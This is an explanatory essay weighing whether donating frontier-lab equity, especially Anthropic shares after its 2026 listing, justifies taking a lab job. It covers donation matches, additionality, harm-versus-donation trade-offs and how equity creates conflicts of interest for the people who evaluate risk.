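# Is donating frontier-lab equity a good reason to work at an AI lab?

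## The argument and the money behind it

Earning to give means choosing a job for its pay in order to donate much of it. The practice comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with money and careers. The standard example of earning to give used to be a banker or trader who lives modestly and donates the rest of their income. More recently, some people in the movement have made similar or larger sums at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

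Labs pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares that an employee earns over several years (vesting). While a company is private, its shares are hard to sell, so a donor can do little with them. That changed for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a record valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of the company's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell vested stock. About half of the staff take part in a donation match, in which the company gives charity extra shares for each share an employee pledges.

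Some of the people who hold these shares also fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. For them the donations are part of the case for taking the job, or for staying in it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The job yields large donations that nobody would otherwise have made.
2. The money does much good.
3. The job does less harm than the donations do good, and it is not wrong in itself.
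4. The stake in the company corrupts neither the donor's judgement nor the organisations that receive the money.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. It also differs from a more familiar reason for joining a lab, that the safety work done there matters. That reason doesn't depend on high pay, whereas earning to give should work just as well for a recruiter or a sales engineer whose work has no bearing on safety. Many people will hold both reasons, and they can easily use one to make up for weaknesses in the other. The harm and the possible corruption raise questions of ethics and psychology. The first two premises are mostly about money, and a good deal of evidence about it has become public since the listing.

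### Who has promised what

Anthropic's charitable wealth sits in three places, and different people control each of them.

Anthropic matches the equity its employees pledge to donate, and the employees control the match. For those hired in 2024 or earlier, the company contributes three shares for each share pledged, on up to half of their equity. For later hires, it contributes one share for each share pledged, on up to a quarter. Much of this stock goes into donor-advised funds (DAFs), charitable accounts whose donors cannot take money back but can advise when and to whom it is paid out. The company contributes Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares carry no votes but otherwise have the same rights as ordinary Class A shares, and they generally convert into Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that sells them should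 therefore get the full market price.

The founders' pledge is much larger and less binding. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which came to $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) found that the company's prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

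Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total. According to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI, and none of its shares will go to lobbying or political giving. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. If that baseline is the $83 listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the next 2% could be added at about $124.50 a share and would be worth some $42 billion. Anthropic still controls the shares because the fund is a limited liability company that it wholly owns, and there is no timetable for paying anything out.

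Holders can sell almost none of this stock yet. Most are under a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell most of their shares. It lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, or slightly less if first-quarter results come out sooner. The co-founders must wait up to 365 days, until November 2027, though they may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued that stake at about $130 billion in October 2026. The foundation has that stake whether or not any particular employee donates, so it does nothing to justify taking a job there. An OpenAI employee would have to base the argument on their own shares, without assuming a donation match like Anthropic's.

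### The $156 billion estimate

The most widely circulated figure after the listing was TechCrunch's estimate that Anthropic's commitments could bring $156 billion to charity. The estimate assumed a price of about $95 a share and included about $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion for employees' pledges and $53 billion for the company's match on those pledges. It excluded the founders' pledge.

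All of this is stock, so the total moves with the market, and the market has moved a lot. Shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. By December 3 they had climbed to $121.04, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). Holding the number of shares fixed gives the following values, in billions of dollars:

| | At $83 (listing price) | At $95 (TechCrunch's estimate) | At $121.04 (December 3) |
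|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 80 | 102 |
| Employees' pledges | 20 | 23 | 29 |
| Company match | 46 | 53 | 68 |
| Total | 136 | 156 | 199 |
| Founders' pledge (not in the total) | 112 | 128 | 163 |

Only the two middle rows matter to someone deciding about a job. The fund will hold its 5%, and the founders will keep or break their promises, no matter who works at Anthropic. Employees' choices control only the $23 billion and the $53 billion, about half of the headline number.

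Most of the pledged stock probably belongs to people who joined in 2024 or earlier. If every pledged share earns a match at one of the two rates, an overall ratio of 53 to 23 means roughly two thirds of the stock earns the 3-to-1 rate, which only they receive. Spread over half of 5,300 staff, the pledges average nearly $9 million per person, though the average for recent hires must be far lower.

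### What one employee can give

Suppose two employees each hold $10 million of vested shares. The first joined in 2023 and pledges the maximum of $5 million. Anthropic adds $15 million, charity receives $20 million, and the employee keeps $5 million. The second joined in 2025 and also pledges the maximum, which for this employee is $2.5 million. Anthropic adds another $2.5 million, charity receives $5 million, and the employee keeps $7.5 million.

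Later hires can give more than a quarter, but the company doesn't match anything above that. A later hire who gave away the entire $10 million would send $12.5 million to charity, less than the early hire sends by giving half. Much of the enthusiasm about lab equity is based on the 3-to-1 match, which new hires can't get.

### Is the money additional?

Three quarters of the early hire's $20 million comes from Anthropic's match. Anthropic funds the match by issuing new shares rather than spending cash, so every existing holder then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic disclosed a large non-cash expense to prospective investors before the listing, and treats that expense as a cost to shareholders.

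At $95 a share, a $53 billion match is about 560 million of the company's roughly 16.9 billion shares, so it costs the other holders around 3% of the company. Some of those holders had already promised their stock to charity. The founders' pledge covers about 8% of the shares, the Public Benefit Fund holds 5%, and employees have pledged a little over 1%. So about $14 of every $100 the match delivers comes from stock already committed to charity, assuming the founders keep their word. The other $86 comes from investors, staff and the founders' retained shares, and most of those people would presumably have kept it. The match creates no new wealth, but most of it seems to be new money for charity.

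A harder objection to answer is that Anthropic might have given the matching shares away anyway. By setting up the fund, the company showed that it will donate stock without any employee asking. If unmatched shares would have gone to the fund, an employee's pledge changes who picks the charity but not how much Anthropic gives. Only the board could say whether that is so. Even then, picking the charity may be worth a lot to a donor with unusual priorities.

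If a candidate turns Anthropic down, the company hires someone else and pays that person in equity too, some of which might also go to charity. About half of the staff take part in the match. If we crudely assume that a replacement would have an even chance of pledging the same amount, the later hire's $5 million adds only $2.5 million, on average, to what charity would have received anyway. A candidate who would otherwise have earned and donated well at a bank or a software company should subtract those donations as well. A replacement might have given to different causes, though, such as an opera house, so someone confident of choosing much better causes than the average colleague can reasonably count more of the $5 million.

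### Where the money will go

The argument also assumes that the money does much good, and the evidence for this is thinner. Some of the windfall will go to AI safety, which is where people who worry about AI tend to picture it going. Olson notes that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, and The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* put the movement's possible gain from AI listings in the tens of billions. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and many Anthropic employees are not effective altruists.

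The plans known so far cover many causes. Pollard found that antipoverty and wild-animal charities were preparing for growth, that the philosopher Peter Singer called the moment a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty, and that at least one co-founder was about to donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. Anthropic has announced $200 million for studying and softening AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending, separate from the charitable pledges. Anthropic says it keeps its AI safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value, which suggests that the Public Benefit Fund will mostly serve other purposes.

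Even a small share of this money would be large by the standards of the field. Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $8 billion to all of its causes since 2014, including global health and animal welfare. The employee pledges and their match came to $76 billion at $95 a share. If donors sent a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would receive $7.6 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all of its causes. The tenth is a guess, too uncertain to plan around, but it shows why someone who means to fund AI safety should count only the money they will direct themselves and should expect others to fund the field too.

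### Will donors follow through?

Pledging shares is easy while they cannot be sold. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of peril around AI to make these donors act with more urgency than earlier ones. This is one historian's judgement, not a measured rate, but it gives some reason to doubt that the founders will donate the full $112 billion, a pledge they can revoke at will.

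Employees' donations are safer in one respect, because donors cannot take shares back once they are in a donor-advised fund. But as Canelakes points out, US law does not require these funds to pay out any money each year, and a donor can take credit for giving years before any working charity receives the money. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects AI workers to give quickly, though he also has a business reason to say so. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, was more cautious, saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A good grant depends on someone having already built a competent organisation to receive it.

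A candidate who doubts they will follow through on donating can move shares into a charitable fund as soon as the rules permit and set a schedule for grants. Without a commitment like this, it would be generous to count the donation at full value when deciding whether to take the job.

### Early money and late money

By late 2025, with a listing in prospect, some effective altruist donors were already arguing that they should give sooner. To illustrate their reasoning, suppose other donors will give a cause $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone has $200,000 to add. If each doubling of a budget does about the same amount of good (a logarithmic return), the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the budget. A dollar this year then does ten times as much good as a dollar next year, so the donor should give all $200,000 now.

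The case does not depend on that exact curve. Charities cannot hire ten times as many good people in a year, and getting money early lets them recruit and build the systems they will need to spend more later. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is already doing this. Its recipients need mobile phones, so this year it secured investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones. Coefficient Giving has raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said it wants "to spend faster in response to these trends."

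One reply is that Anthropic's donors can also follow this logic and spread their grants over a decade, which would shrink the premium on early money. But they cannot give much before the spring of 2027, so some premium on giving before then will remain. Causes also differ in how much money they can absorb. Cash transfers can absorb billions before the next household is much less poor than the last, but a research field with a few hundred qualified people cannot. A donor who is independent of the big funders may also be more valuable than the size of their donations would imply. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who leads Wild Animal Initiative, expects midsize donors to play an outsize role because effective altruists have learned not to rely on any single funder.

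The same reasoning weakens the case for taking a lab job in order to donate. Earning to give is most valuable when money is scarce. As lab wealth reaches the causes that effective altruists favour, those causes will be shorter of people who can turn money into results: researchers, managers, founders of new organisations and grantmakers with good judgement. Someone able enough to get an offer from Anthropic may be one of those people, and their donations would then be less useful to these causes than their work.

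How much this matters depends on when a person joined. An early hire may already own vested shares worth tens of millions, with a 3-to-1 match on half of them. But they could resign and still donate those shares, so unless leaving would forfeit the match, only the equity still to vest could justify staying.

Someone joining Anthropic in December 2026 is in a weaker position than earlier hires on nearly every count. The company matches donations 1-to-1 on a quarter of their equity. Their shares vest over several years, so most of their donations will come after the lock-ups end and earlier hires have begun to give. The share price also already reflects Anthropic's success. At $121 a share, the company is worth around $2.2 trillion, and a tenfold gain like the one that made early employees rich would take it to $22 trillion.

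About $2.5 million of the later hire's $5 million is additional, allowing for a replacement who might have pledged too. If funding for the chosen cause grows tenfold before the money arrives, and returns are logarithmic, that $2.5 million does as much good as $250,000 given today. If funding only doubles, it is worth $1.25 million. Either sum is more than most people will give in a lifetime, but far less than $20 million. A newcomer has to weigh this discounted amount against whatever harm the job may do.

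## Whether donations can justify work that may do harm

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, a chemist with a young family, cannot find work. A colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will advance the research faster. If only outcomes matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this answer ignored George's integrity, because it requires him to treat the convictions he has built his life around as just one more consideration to weigh.

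Unlike George, who would do good by working less zealously than his rival, someone who earns to give does the job well and does good with the pay. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gave four arguments for earning to give in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014). A high earner can pay for several charity workers, can fund whatever does the most good, and can switch causes when the evidence changes. And whoever would otherwise have held the job would probably give away much less. MacAskill acknowledged that his case was somewhat consequentialist, in that it judged careers by their results, but he held that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference. According to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he later came to think that only a small proportion of people should earn to give.

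MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, and co-wrote its guidance on harmful jobs. That guidance, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem larger than the harms. The work may violate people's rights, damage the worker's character or their movement's reputation, or encourage others to take similar jobs without donating. People also overestimate the benefits of their own plans, and 80,000 Hours urges special caution when the plan brings them money or status. Fewer than a quarter of the 931 philosophers in one survey leaned towards consequentialism, so it would be rash to assume that only results matter. There is also often a similar but harmless job that is almost as good.

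These reasons concern three separate questions: whether a job does harm on balance, whether donations can outweigh that harm, and whether doing the harm is permissible even if donations can outweigh it.

### The break-even condition

Add up what an employee gives to charity over their whole time in the job, including any match, and call it D. Call the harm their work does H. If they turned the job down, someone else would take it, donate D₀ and do harm H₀. If each donated dollar does an amount of good G, the donations outweigh the harm when

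G × (D − D₀) > H − H₀

For the recent Anthropic hire with $10 million of shares, D was $5 million and D₀ was $2.5 million, so the left-hand side is the good that $2.5 million can do. Nobody knows the size of the harm, so the figures for it here are illustrative. Suppose the AI industry adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, and 20,000 workers contribute equally to that risk. Each worker then adds five chances in a million, or 40,000 deaths on average. If the replacement would do 90% as much harm, the employee is responsible for the remaining 4,000.

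80,000 Hours used an older estimate that $50,000 donated to malaria charities saves about seven lives, so $2.5 million would save about 350. There is no such estimate for AI safety, but if every $20 billion lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, $2.5 million would save 10,000 lives on average.

| Illustrative case | Lives saved by extra donations | Lives lost through extra harm | Do donations outweigh the harm? |
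|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity; replacement does 90% as much harm | 350 | 4,000 | No |
| AI safety; replacement does 90% as much harm | 10,000 | 4,000 | Yes, 2.5 times over |
| AI safety; replacement does 50% as much harm | 10,000 | 20,000 | No |
| AI safety; 90% as much harm, but funding has grown tenfold | 1,000 | 4,000 | No |

Someone who fears AI has a weak case for working at a lab to fund malaria charities, because saving 350 lives offsets only about a one-in-23-million chance of human extinction. The case for giving to AI safety is stronger, because anyone who thinks the risk is large and that money can reduce it should also think that G is large. But modest changes to the assumptions, which no one can check, reverse the result.

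Earning to give looked much safer in finance than it does at an AI lab. 80,000 Hours considered someone who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to a malaria charity. It put the harm from a typical finance job at roughly $40,000 to $70,000 a year and the good from the donation at more than 50 times as much. That margin leaves room for large errors. It also depends on harms that economists can at least roughly estimate in dollars, which they can't do for a small contribution to a possible extinction.

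Even a job that passes the test may be the wrong one to take. In the one successful case, the employee saves a net 6,000 lives. On the same assumptions, $1.5 million of extra donations to AI safety from a harmless job would save as many. A good software engineer or trader might donate that much over several years, and direct work might do even more good.

### How replaceable is a lab employee?

The table shows that the result depends heavily on who would otherwise take the job. If the next candidate would do exactly the same work, the harm term is zero and even a small donation is enough to favor taking the job. Many people in the industry seem to reason this way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in July 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun described a widespread belief among AI workers that somebody is bound to build superintelligence, which she summed up as "If I don't do it, they're going to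 do it."

Replacement is rarely complete, though. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a job offer is evidence that the company expects you to do the job better than the next person on its list. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High pay and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case an extra willing candidate means that more work gets done. 80,000 Hours had already backed away from its early emphasis on replaceability when *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warned that people with a good fit for a job probably aren't especially replaceable, and that anyone who relies on the argument needs a detailed analysis of their own case.

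The simple comparison between two candidates also leaves out what the rejected candidate does next. That person takes another job and displaces someone there, who then does the same. Todd (2012) called this the iteration effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* Suppose the runner-up for a post at Anthropic goes to OpenAI instead. Anthropic has the same number of staff either way, but the AI industry may have one more capable worker. For someone worried about the industry as a whole, H₀ then cancels much less of H than it first seemed to.

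When counting the harm, a candidate cannot assume a replacement who would do the job equally well and then, when counting the donations, assume a different one who would give little, because the same person would supply both H₀ and D₀. The ideal case for earning to give is a job that many people could do equally well but that few donors would take. Some support roles may come close to this, but the jobs of star researchers, who have the most to give, do not.

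### Does lab work speed up the race?

Critics worry mainly about acceleration, meaning that lab work brings dangerous AI capabilities sooner and leaves less time to make them safe. Advocates of a pause in AI development say that frontier labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman AI, which nobody knows how to control. On this view, even safety work often speeds up AI development, because customers and investors prefer models that follow instructions. Some of these critics advise every engineer who asks not to work at the labs. Employees who sell the models or recruit researchers contribute less directly, by bringing in the money and people needed for the next model.

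Some critics go further and call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". Several of the founders helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, before leaving OpenAI to start a company that promised to put safety first. They also published research showing how reliably models improve with more data and computing power. The usual defence is that another company would soon have done the same. The critics reply that Google, which had invented the underlying technology, held back from spending on the same scale until ChatGPT alarmed it. This is decent evidence that a few people leading the research can change the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that one more hire can do so at a company that already has 5,300 employees.

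Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects this kind of reasoning altogether. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* recounts her decade as an organiser in effective altruism, before she broke with the movement over AI. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60% and compared lab employees' excuses to the Nuremberg defence of following orders. She said their version is "I had to because of the counterfactual", and that the counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise) is whatever they want it to be. Her warning applies fairly to the break-even condition, because two of its five terms describe a person the candidate will never meet, and the candidate gets to estimate both.

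Elmore is harsher than many people who share her aim, and she does not speak for all of them. PauseAI, the wider campaign, has cut ties with her group, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told effective altruists that they should be ashamed of their complicity. One commenter reported giving $30,000 to PauseAI and objected to being written off. Another thought she was really criticizing only people who believe the labs have a double-digit chance of killing everyone but are still friendly with the labs or take their salaries. That description fits many of the people who would use donations to justify a lab job.

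Other replies dispute that the work does harm. One commenter argued that raising a lab's chance of building safe superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would be a huge achievement for one person. That may be true, but it supports only jobs in safety research, so it doesn't justify a donor's job in sales. 80,000 Hours gives two replies that would apply to more jobs. Slowing AI now might lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because computing power would keep accumulating. And a lab much more careful than its rivals might reduce the danger by staying ahead of them. Both are possible, though the second depends on trusting a particular company, and one lab's progress can also push the others to go faster.

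Models now write most of the code at leading labs, which makes it harder to estimate what one more hire adds. If progress is limited mainly by computing power for experiments, another engineer adds little, because they mostly compete with colleagues for the same chips. But if the main limit is the number of people who can choose good experiments and check the models' work, each hire may now direct far more work than an engineer did in 2023. A company that gives someone shares worth millions presumably expects to gain more than that from hiring them, so the pay that makes a large donation possible is also a sign that the employee speeds the company up.

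### Working for a company that may do net harm

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent years writing about the dangers of AI at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape the character of its models. He said publicly that technology like Anthropic's had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. *The moral critic of the AI industry* quotes Elmore calling him a "sellout". She told Shapira that he had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that hiring someone so respected had reassured other employees about their own choices. If she is right about the effect on other employees, his move did the kind of hidden harm that 80,000 Hours warns about.

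Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is well placed to do useful safety research, set better norms for the industry and support regulation. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he doesn't think the decision depends on it. By default, he says, an employee strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so working for a harmful one usually does harm. But a person's own work can do enough good to outweigh that harm, and he thinks this is true of some safety researchers he knows.

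This defence does not easily extend to a job that only the donations justify. Carlsmith's examples are people whose daily work makes AI safer, whereas a sales engineer's daily work helps the company grow, which is the default effect he describes. The donations could still outweigh that effect, but only if they meet the break-even condition.

His first claim doesn't help the argument from donations much either. If Anthropic does more good than harm, ordinary jobs there are probably fine even without the donations. If it is very harmful, the donations are too small to make up for it. They change the answer only if the harm is real but small enough for one person's giving to offset. In the illustration, the job could add at most a 1.25-in-a-million chance of catastrophe beyond what a replacement would add.

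### Imposing a risk without consent

Even if the donations do more good than the work does harm, taking the job may still be wrong. Most people think it wrong to kill one person and use the organs to save five. 80,000 Hours suggests, from a rough reading of the philosophical literature, that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though other views range from 10 to over 1,000 times. Benefits two to five times larger than the harm may be enough if the harm is only a side effect, or if the people who suffer it have agreed to the risk.

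Nobody at a lab wants a catastrophe, so the harm is a side effect. The lack of consent is the bigger difficulty. Professional investors who lose money to a hedge fund knew the risks when they started trading, but most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill have never agreed to anything. Carlsmith himself thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. 80,000 Hours says it is probably best to refuse the work if its benefits are between one and 100 times the harms and the people harmed do not consent. The only successful case in the table had a benefit-to-harm ratio of 2.5, so it fails this test.

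There are two common replies to the objection that lab employees put people at risk without their consent. One is that every driver does this to strangers too, and a single employee's contribution is tiny. The other is that delay also harms people who haven't consented to it, since some who are ill now might live if AI sped up medical research. Both replies show that a ban on all imposed risk would rule out too much. But drivers follow rules that a public authority has set for everyone's benefit, and they carry insurance, while nothing comparable yet covers the risk of extinction.

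The cause a donor supports also matters here. A malaria donation helps some people while the job endangers others, who get nothing in return. A donation to AI safety lowers the same risk that the job raises, for the same people. If it lowers the risk by more than the job raises it, everyone is safer and has little reason to object. This is a donor's best answer to the objection from consent, but it works only if the money reduces the risk, which is much less certain than the effect of a malaria net.

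### What 80,000 Hours advises

Since 2023 the best-known advice on these jobs has come from 80,000 Hours, which published its article on frontier AI companies in June of that year. It revised the article substantially in August 2024 because it had grown more worried about the companies. In the months before, senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and it had emerged that the company used financial pressure to stop former employees from criticising it. In the current version, which includes some later edits, 80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated".

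80,000 Hours recommends considering roles in safety research, governance and information security. It advises avoiding research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, as well as business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations, unless you trust the company's leadership and structure enough to feel "awesome" about it being a force for good. Donations are not on its list of exceptions. It mentions them only in passing, as one way high pay might let someone have more impact, and immediately warns that the money makes it hard for some people to leave when they think they should.

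Since late 2024, labs have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning done after a model's initial training. The article's view that work at this later stage is less likely to speed up dangerous AI is therefore out of date, and taking a job in it is harder to justify than it was.

80,000 Hours' job board has drawn more anger than the article. Critics ask why a group so worried about AI lists vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some consider even the safety roles public relations. 80,000 Hours replied that it does not list jobs building more capable models at these companies, and that it picks roles it expects to do good. It also said it would never post a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm than the next candidate, because suggesting that to a stranger would be too morally fraught.

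## How owning lab shares can affect an employee's judgement

Employees who apply the break-even condition have to estimate how much harm their own work does, but their shares would probably lose value if the company acted on an alarming estimate. This is a conflict of interest, a stake that gives someone a reason to judge or act differently from how their role requires.

Owning lab shares can bias what employees believe. An engineer whose savings depend on the next model may sincerely read an ambiguous safety test as a pass. Shares can also change what employees want without changing their beliefs. An engineer who knows the model is dangerous may still prefer to release it because the release would earn them a million dollars. A reviewer with no shares can correct a biased reading of the test, but more evidence won't sway someone who already accepts that the model is dangerous and wants the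 money.

Most people who earn to give at a lab have no say over releases, so the main decision their shares could distort is whether to keep the job. A sales engineer, for example, still has to notice when the job has become too harmful to keep, and quitting means losing all their unvested shares.

### Paying safety evaluators in cash

In a September 2024 LessWrong post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl pointed out that labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. A lab's shares would probably fall if it stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a huge sum by doing so. Scholl proposed paying these people in cash instead.

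One commenter objected that evaluators with shares are more convincing. When they call for a halt, colleagues can see that it costs them money too, and may accept the verdict more readily from someone who seems part of the team. Another reader replied that a company shouldn't weigh a risk estimate by how loyal the estimator seems or how much they lost by giving it. The first commenter agreed but doubted that any lab managed risk that well, and still favoured cash over shares.

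Others worried about the cost of replacing equity with cash. One commenter estimated mid-level pay at the large labs at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it equity, so paying a thousand such people entirely in cash would take roughly $600 million more a year. The cost would be lower if only the staff who evaluate risk were paid this way, since they are a small fraction of the total. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because executives and ordinary researchers also influence whether a lab acts on a warning. One commenter wanted all technical and policy staff to go without ordinary equity, and suggested "windfall equity" that would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better.

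Anthropic already applies Scholl's principle to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. Anthropic told investors that the trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". But their formal power is to choose directors, not to judge whether a particular model is ready.

Anthropic also seems to screen job candidates for this problem. According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question suggests Anthropic's leaders take the conflict seriously, but candidates can guess which answer the interviewers want, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching.

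### The exchange under Carlsmith's post

The fullest public argument about whether someone worried about AI should accept lab equity took place in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith had said he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

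Scholl asked in the comments why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity at all. He thought that anyone hired to shape a model's character should first make sure they would not lose a fortune if they concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith also owned shares in other AI-related companies. Scholl would ideally have wanted people like him to sell those too, but considered shares in the employer much worse, because staff have far more influence over their value.

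Carlsmith granted that the conflict of interest was real. He said it could distort beliefs and make what is best for a shareholder differ from what is best for the world. It applied most to leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He thought refusing equity would solve much of the problem, although someone on a cash salary may also avoid making trouble.

On the other hand, he thought the amount of money was too large to turn down casually. He valued it partly for what he could donate, but he was open that he also valued the freedom and security it would give him, and the ability to fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps have children. He also guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that various Anthropic employees had not refused their equity, depending on how much those employees gave and to whom. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the option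 of selling them or giving them up later.

Carlsmith was also unsure what norm to promote. If labs won't replace the equity with an equal amount of cash, pressing safety staff to refuse it would cut their pay a lot. That would give researchers who care about both safety and money another reason to build more capable models instead.

Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, was less worried. They had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. They believed that colleagues, friends and a secure, high-status job distorted their views far more than the shares did. They said even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably had ten times the effect.

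A commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never having thought about the money is weak evidence that it had no influence. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt them, but remained confident that equity was a tiny part of their bias.

The employee may well be right about colleagues and status. Someone surrounded every day by clever, likeable people who think the company is a force for good will find it hard to conclude otherwise. But this doesn't make the equity harmless. Equity and social pressure both encourage people to stay and carry on, and a company can change how it pays people much more easily than it can change who their friends are. One commenter concluded that staff should refuse equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting the views of those around them. For someone considering a job in order to donate, the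 social pressure is a further drawback, because it comes with the job.

### Does pledging the shares remove the conflict?

Employees who pledge shares no longer gain personally when the price of those shares rises, but the charity still gains, and a donor presumably cares about the charity. For example, if withholding a dangerous model would cut the share price by 20%, an employee who had pledged $10 million of vested shares would expect the charity to receive $2 million less.

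| What the employee does | Employee's loss | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $2 million | None |
| Later hire pledges a quarter, matched 1-to-1 | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Early hire pledges half, matched 3-to-1 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Later hire gives away everything | None | $2.5 million |

The early hire's pledge halves the private loss, but the match raises the total at stake from $2 million to $5 million. An employee who took the job to donate may care about the whole $5 million.

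Employees can also find it easier to cite lost donations than a lost second home as a reason not to delay a model. By 80,000 Hours' old malaria estimate, donating the $4 million would save 560 people, so an employee could sincerely argue that a needless delay would kill those people. Hardly anyone would openly argue that a model should go ahead because they want to be richer.

A donor to AI safety who was certain that a model would cause a catastrophe would not hesitate to act because $4 million was at stake. But people at labs are rarely that certain. One commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that AI risk is so hard to measure that even honourable people may rationalise, and that this is why society usually keeps extreme conflicts of interest away from people with a lot of power.

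The employee who had pledged half also said that many colleagues, who held vastly more stock, preferred the same charities. They estimated that they would have had 99% of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed without owning a single share. This weakens every remedy, because an evaluator on a cash salary who cares about those charities will still know that a 20% fall in the share price would take about $15 billion off the $76 billion in employee pledges and matches.

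### Cash, early sale, pledges and refusal

Paying employees in cash instead of shares removes their direct financial stake in the lab and still lets them donate. The main drawback for a donor is losing the donation match, especially for early hires. Few employees can negotiate this change alone, so it is mostly up to companies to make it.

Selling vested shares early has nearly the same effect. A donor-advised fund can also sell the shares it holds and buy assets unrelated to AI, which also protects the charity from a fall in the share price. Unvested shares remain a conflict of interest. Many employees also don't want to sell. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says that before the listing, would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell, and many employees seemed to think the company was worth more than its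 valuation. They may have been right, but people who believe this are also the least likely to see their shares as a conflict that needs correcting.

An irrevocable pledge stops an employee from changing their mind about donating, so it is more useful against greed than against bias. It works best with an instruction to sell the shares as soon as the rules allow. Refusing equity leaves the employee with the least conflict of interest and is the easiest option for outsiders to check. But it gives the charity nothing, so it suits a safety researcher like Carlsmith much better than someone who took the job only for the shares.

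### Lab shares as a hedge

Some donors argue for holding AI shares on purpose, an idea sometimes called mission hedging. These shares should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when money for AI safety may be most needed.

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. Lab shares are worth $4 million in the fast case and $1 million in the slow one, while ordinary investments are worth $2.5 million either way. If a dollar does three times as much good in the fast case, the lab shares do 30% more good on average, even though their average value is the same.

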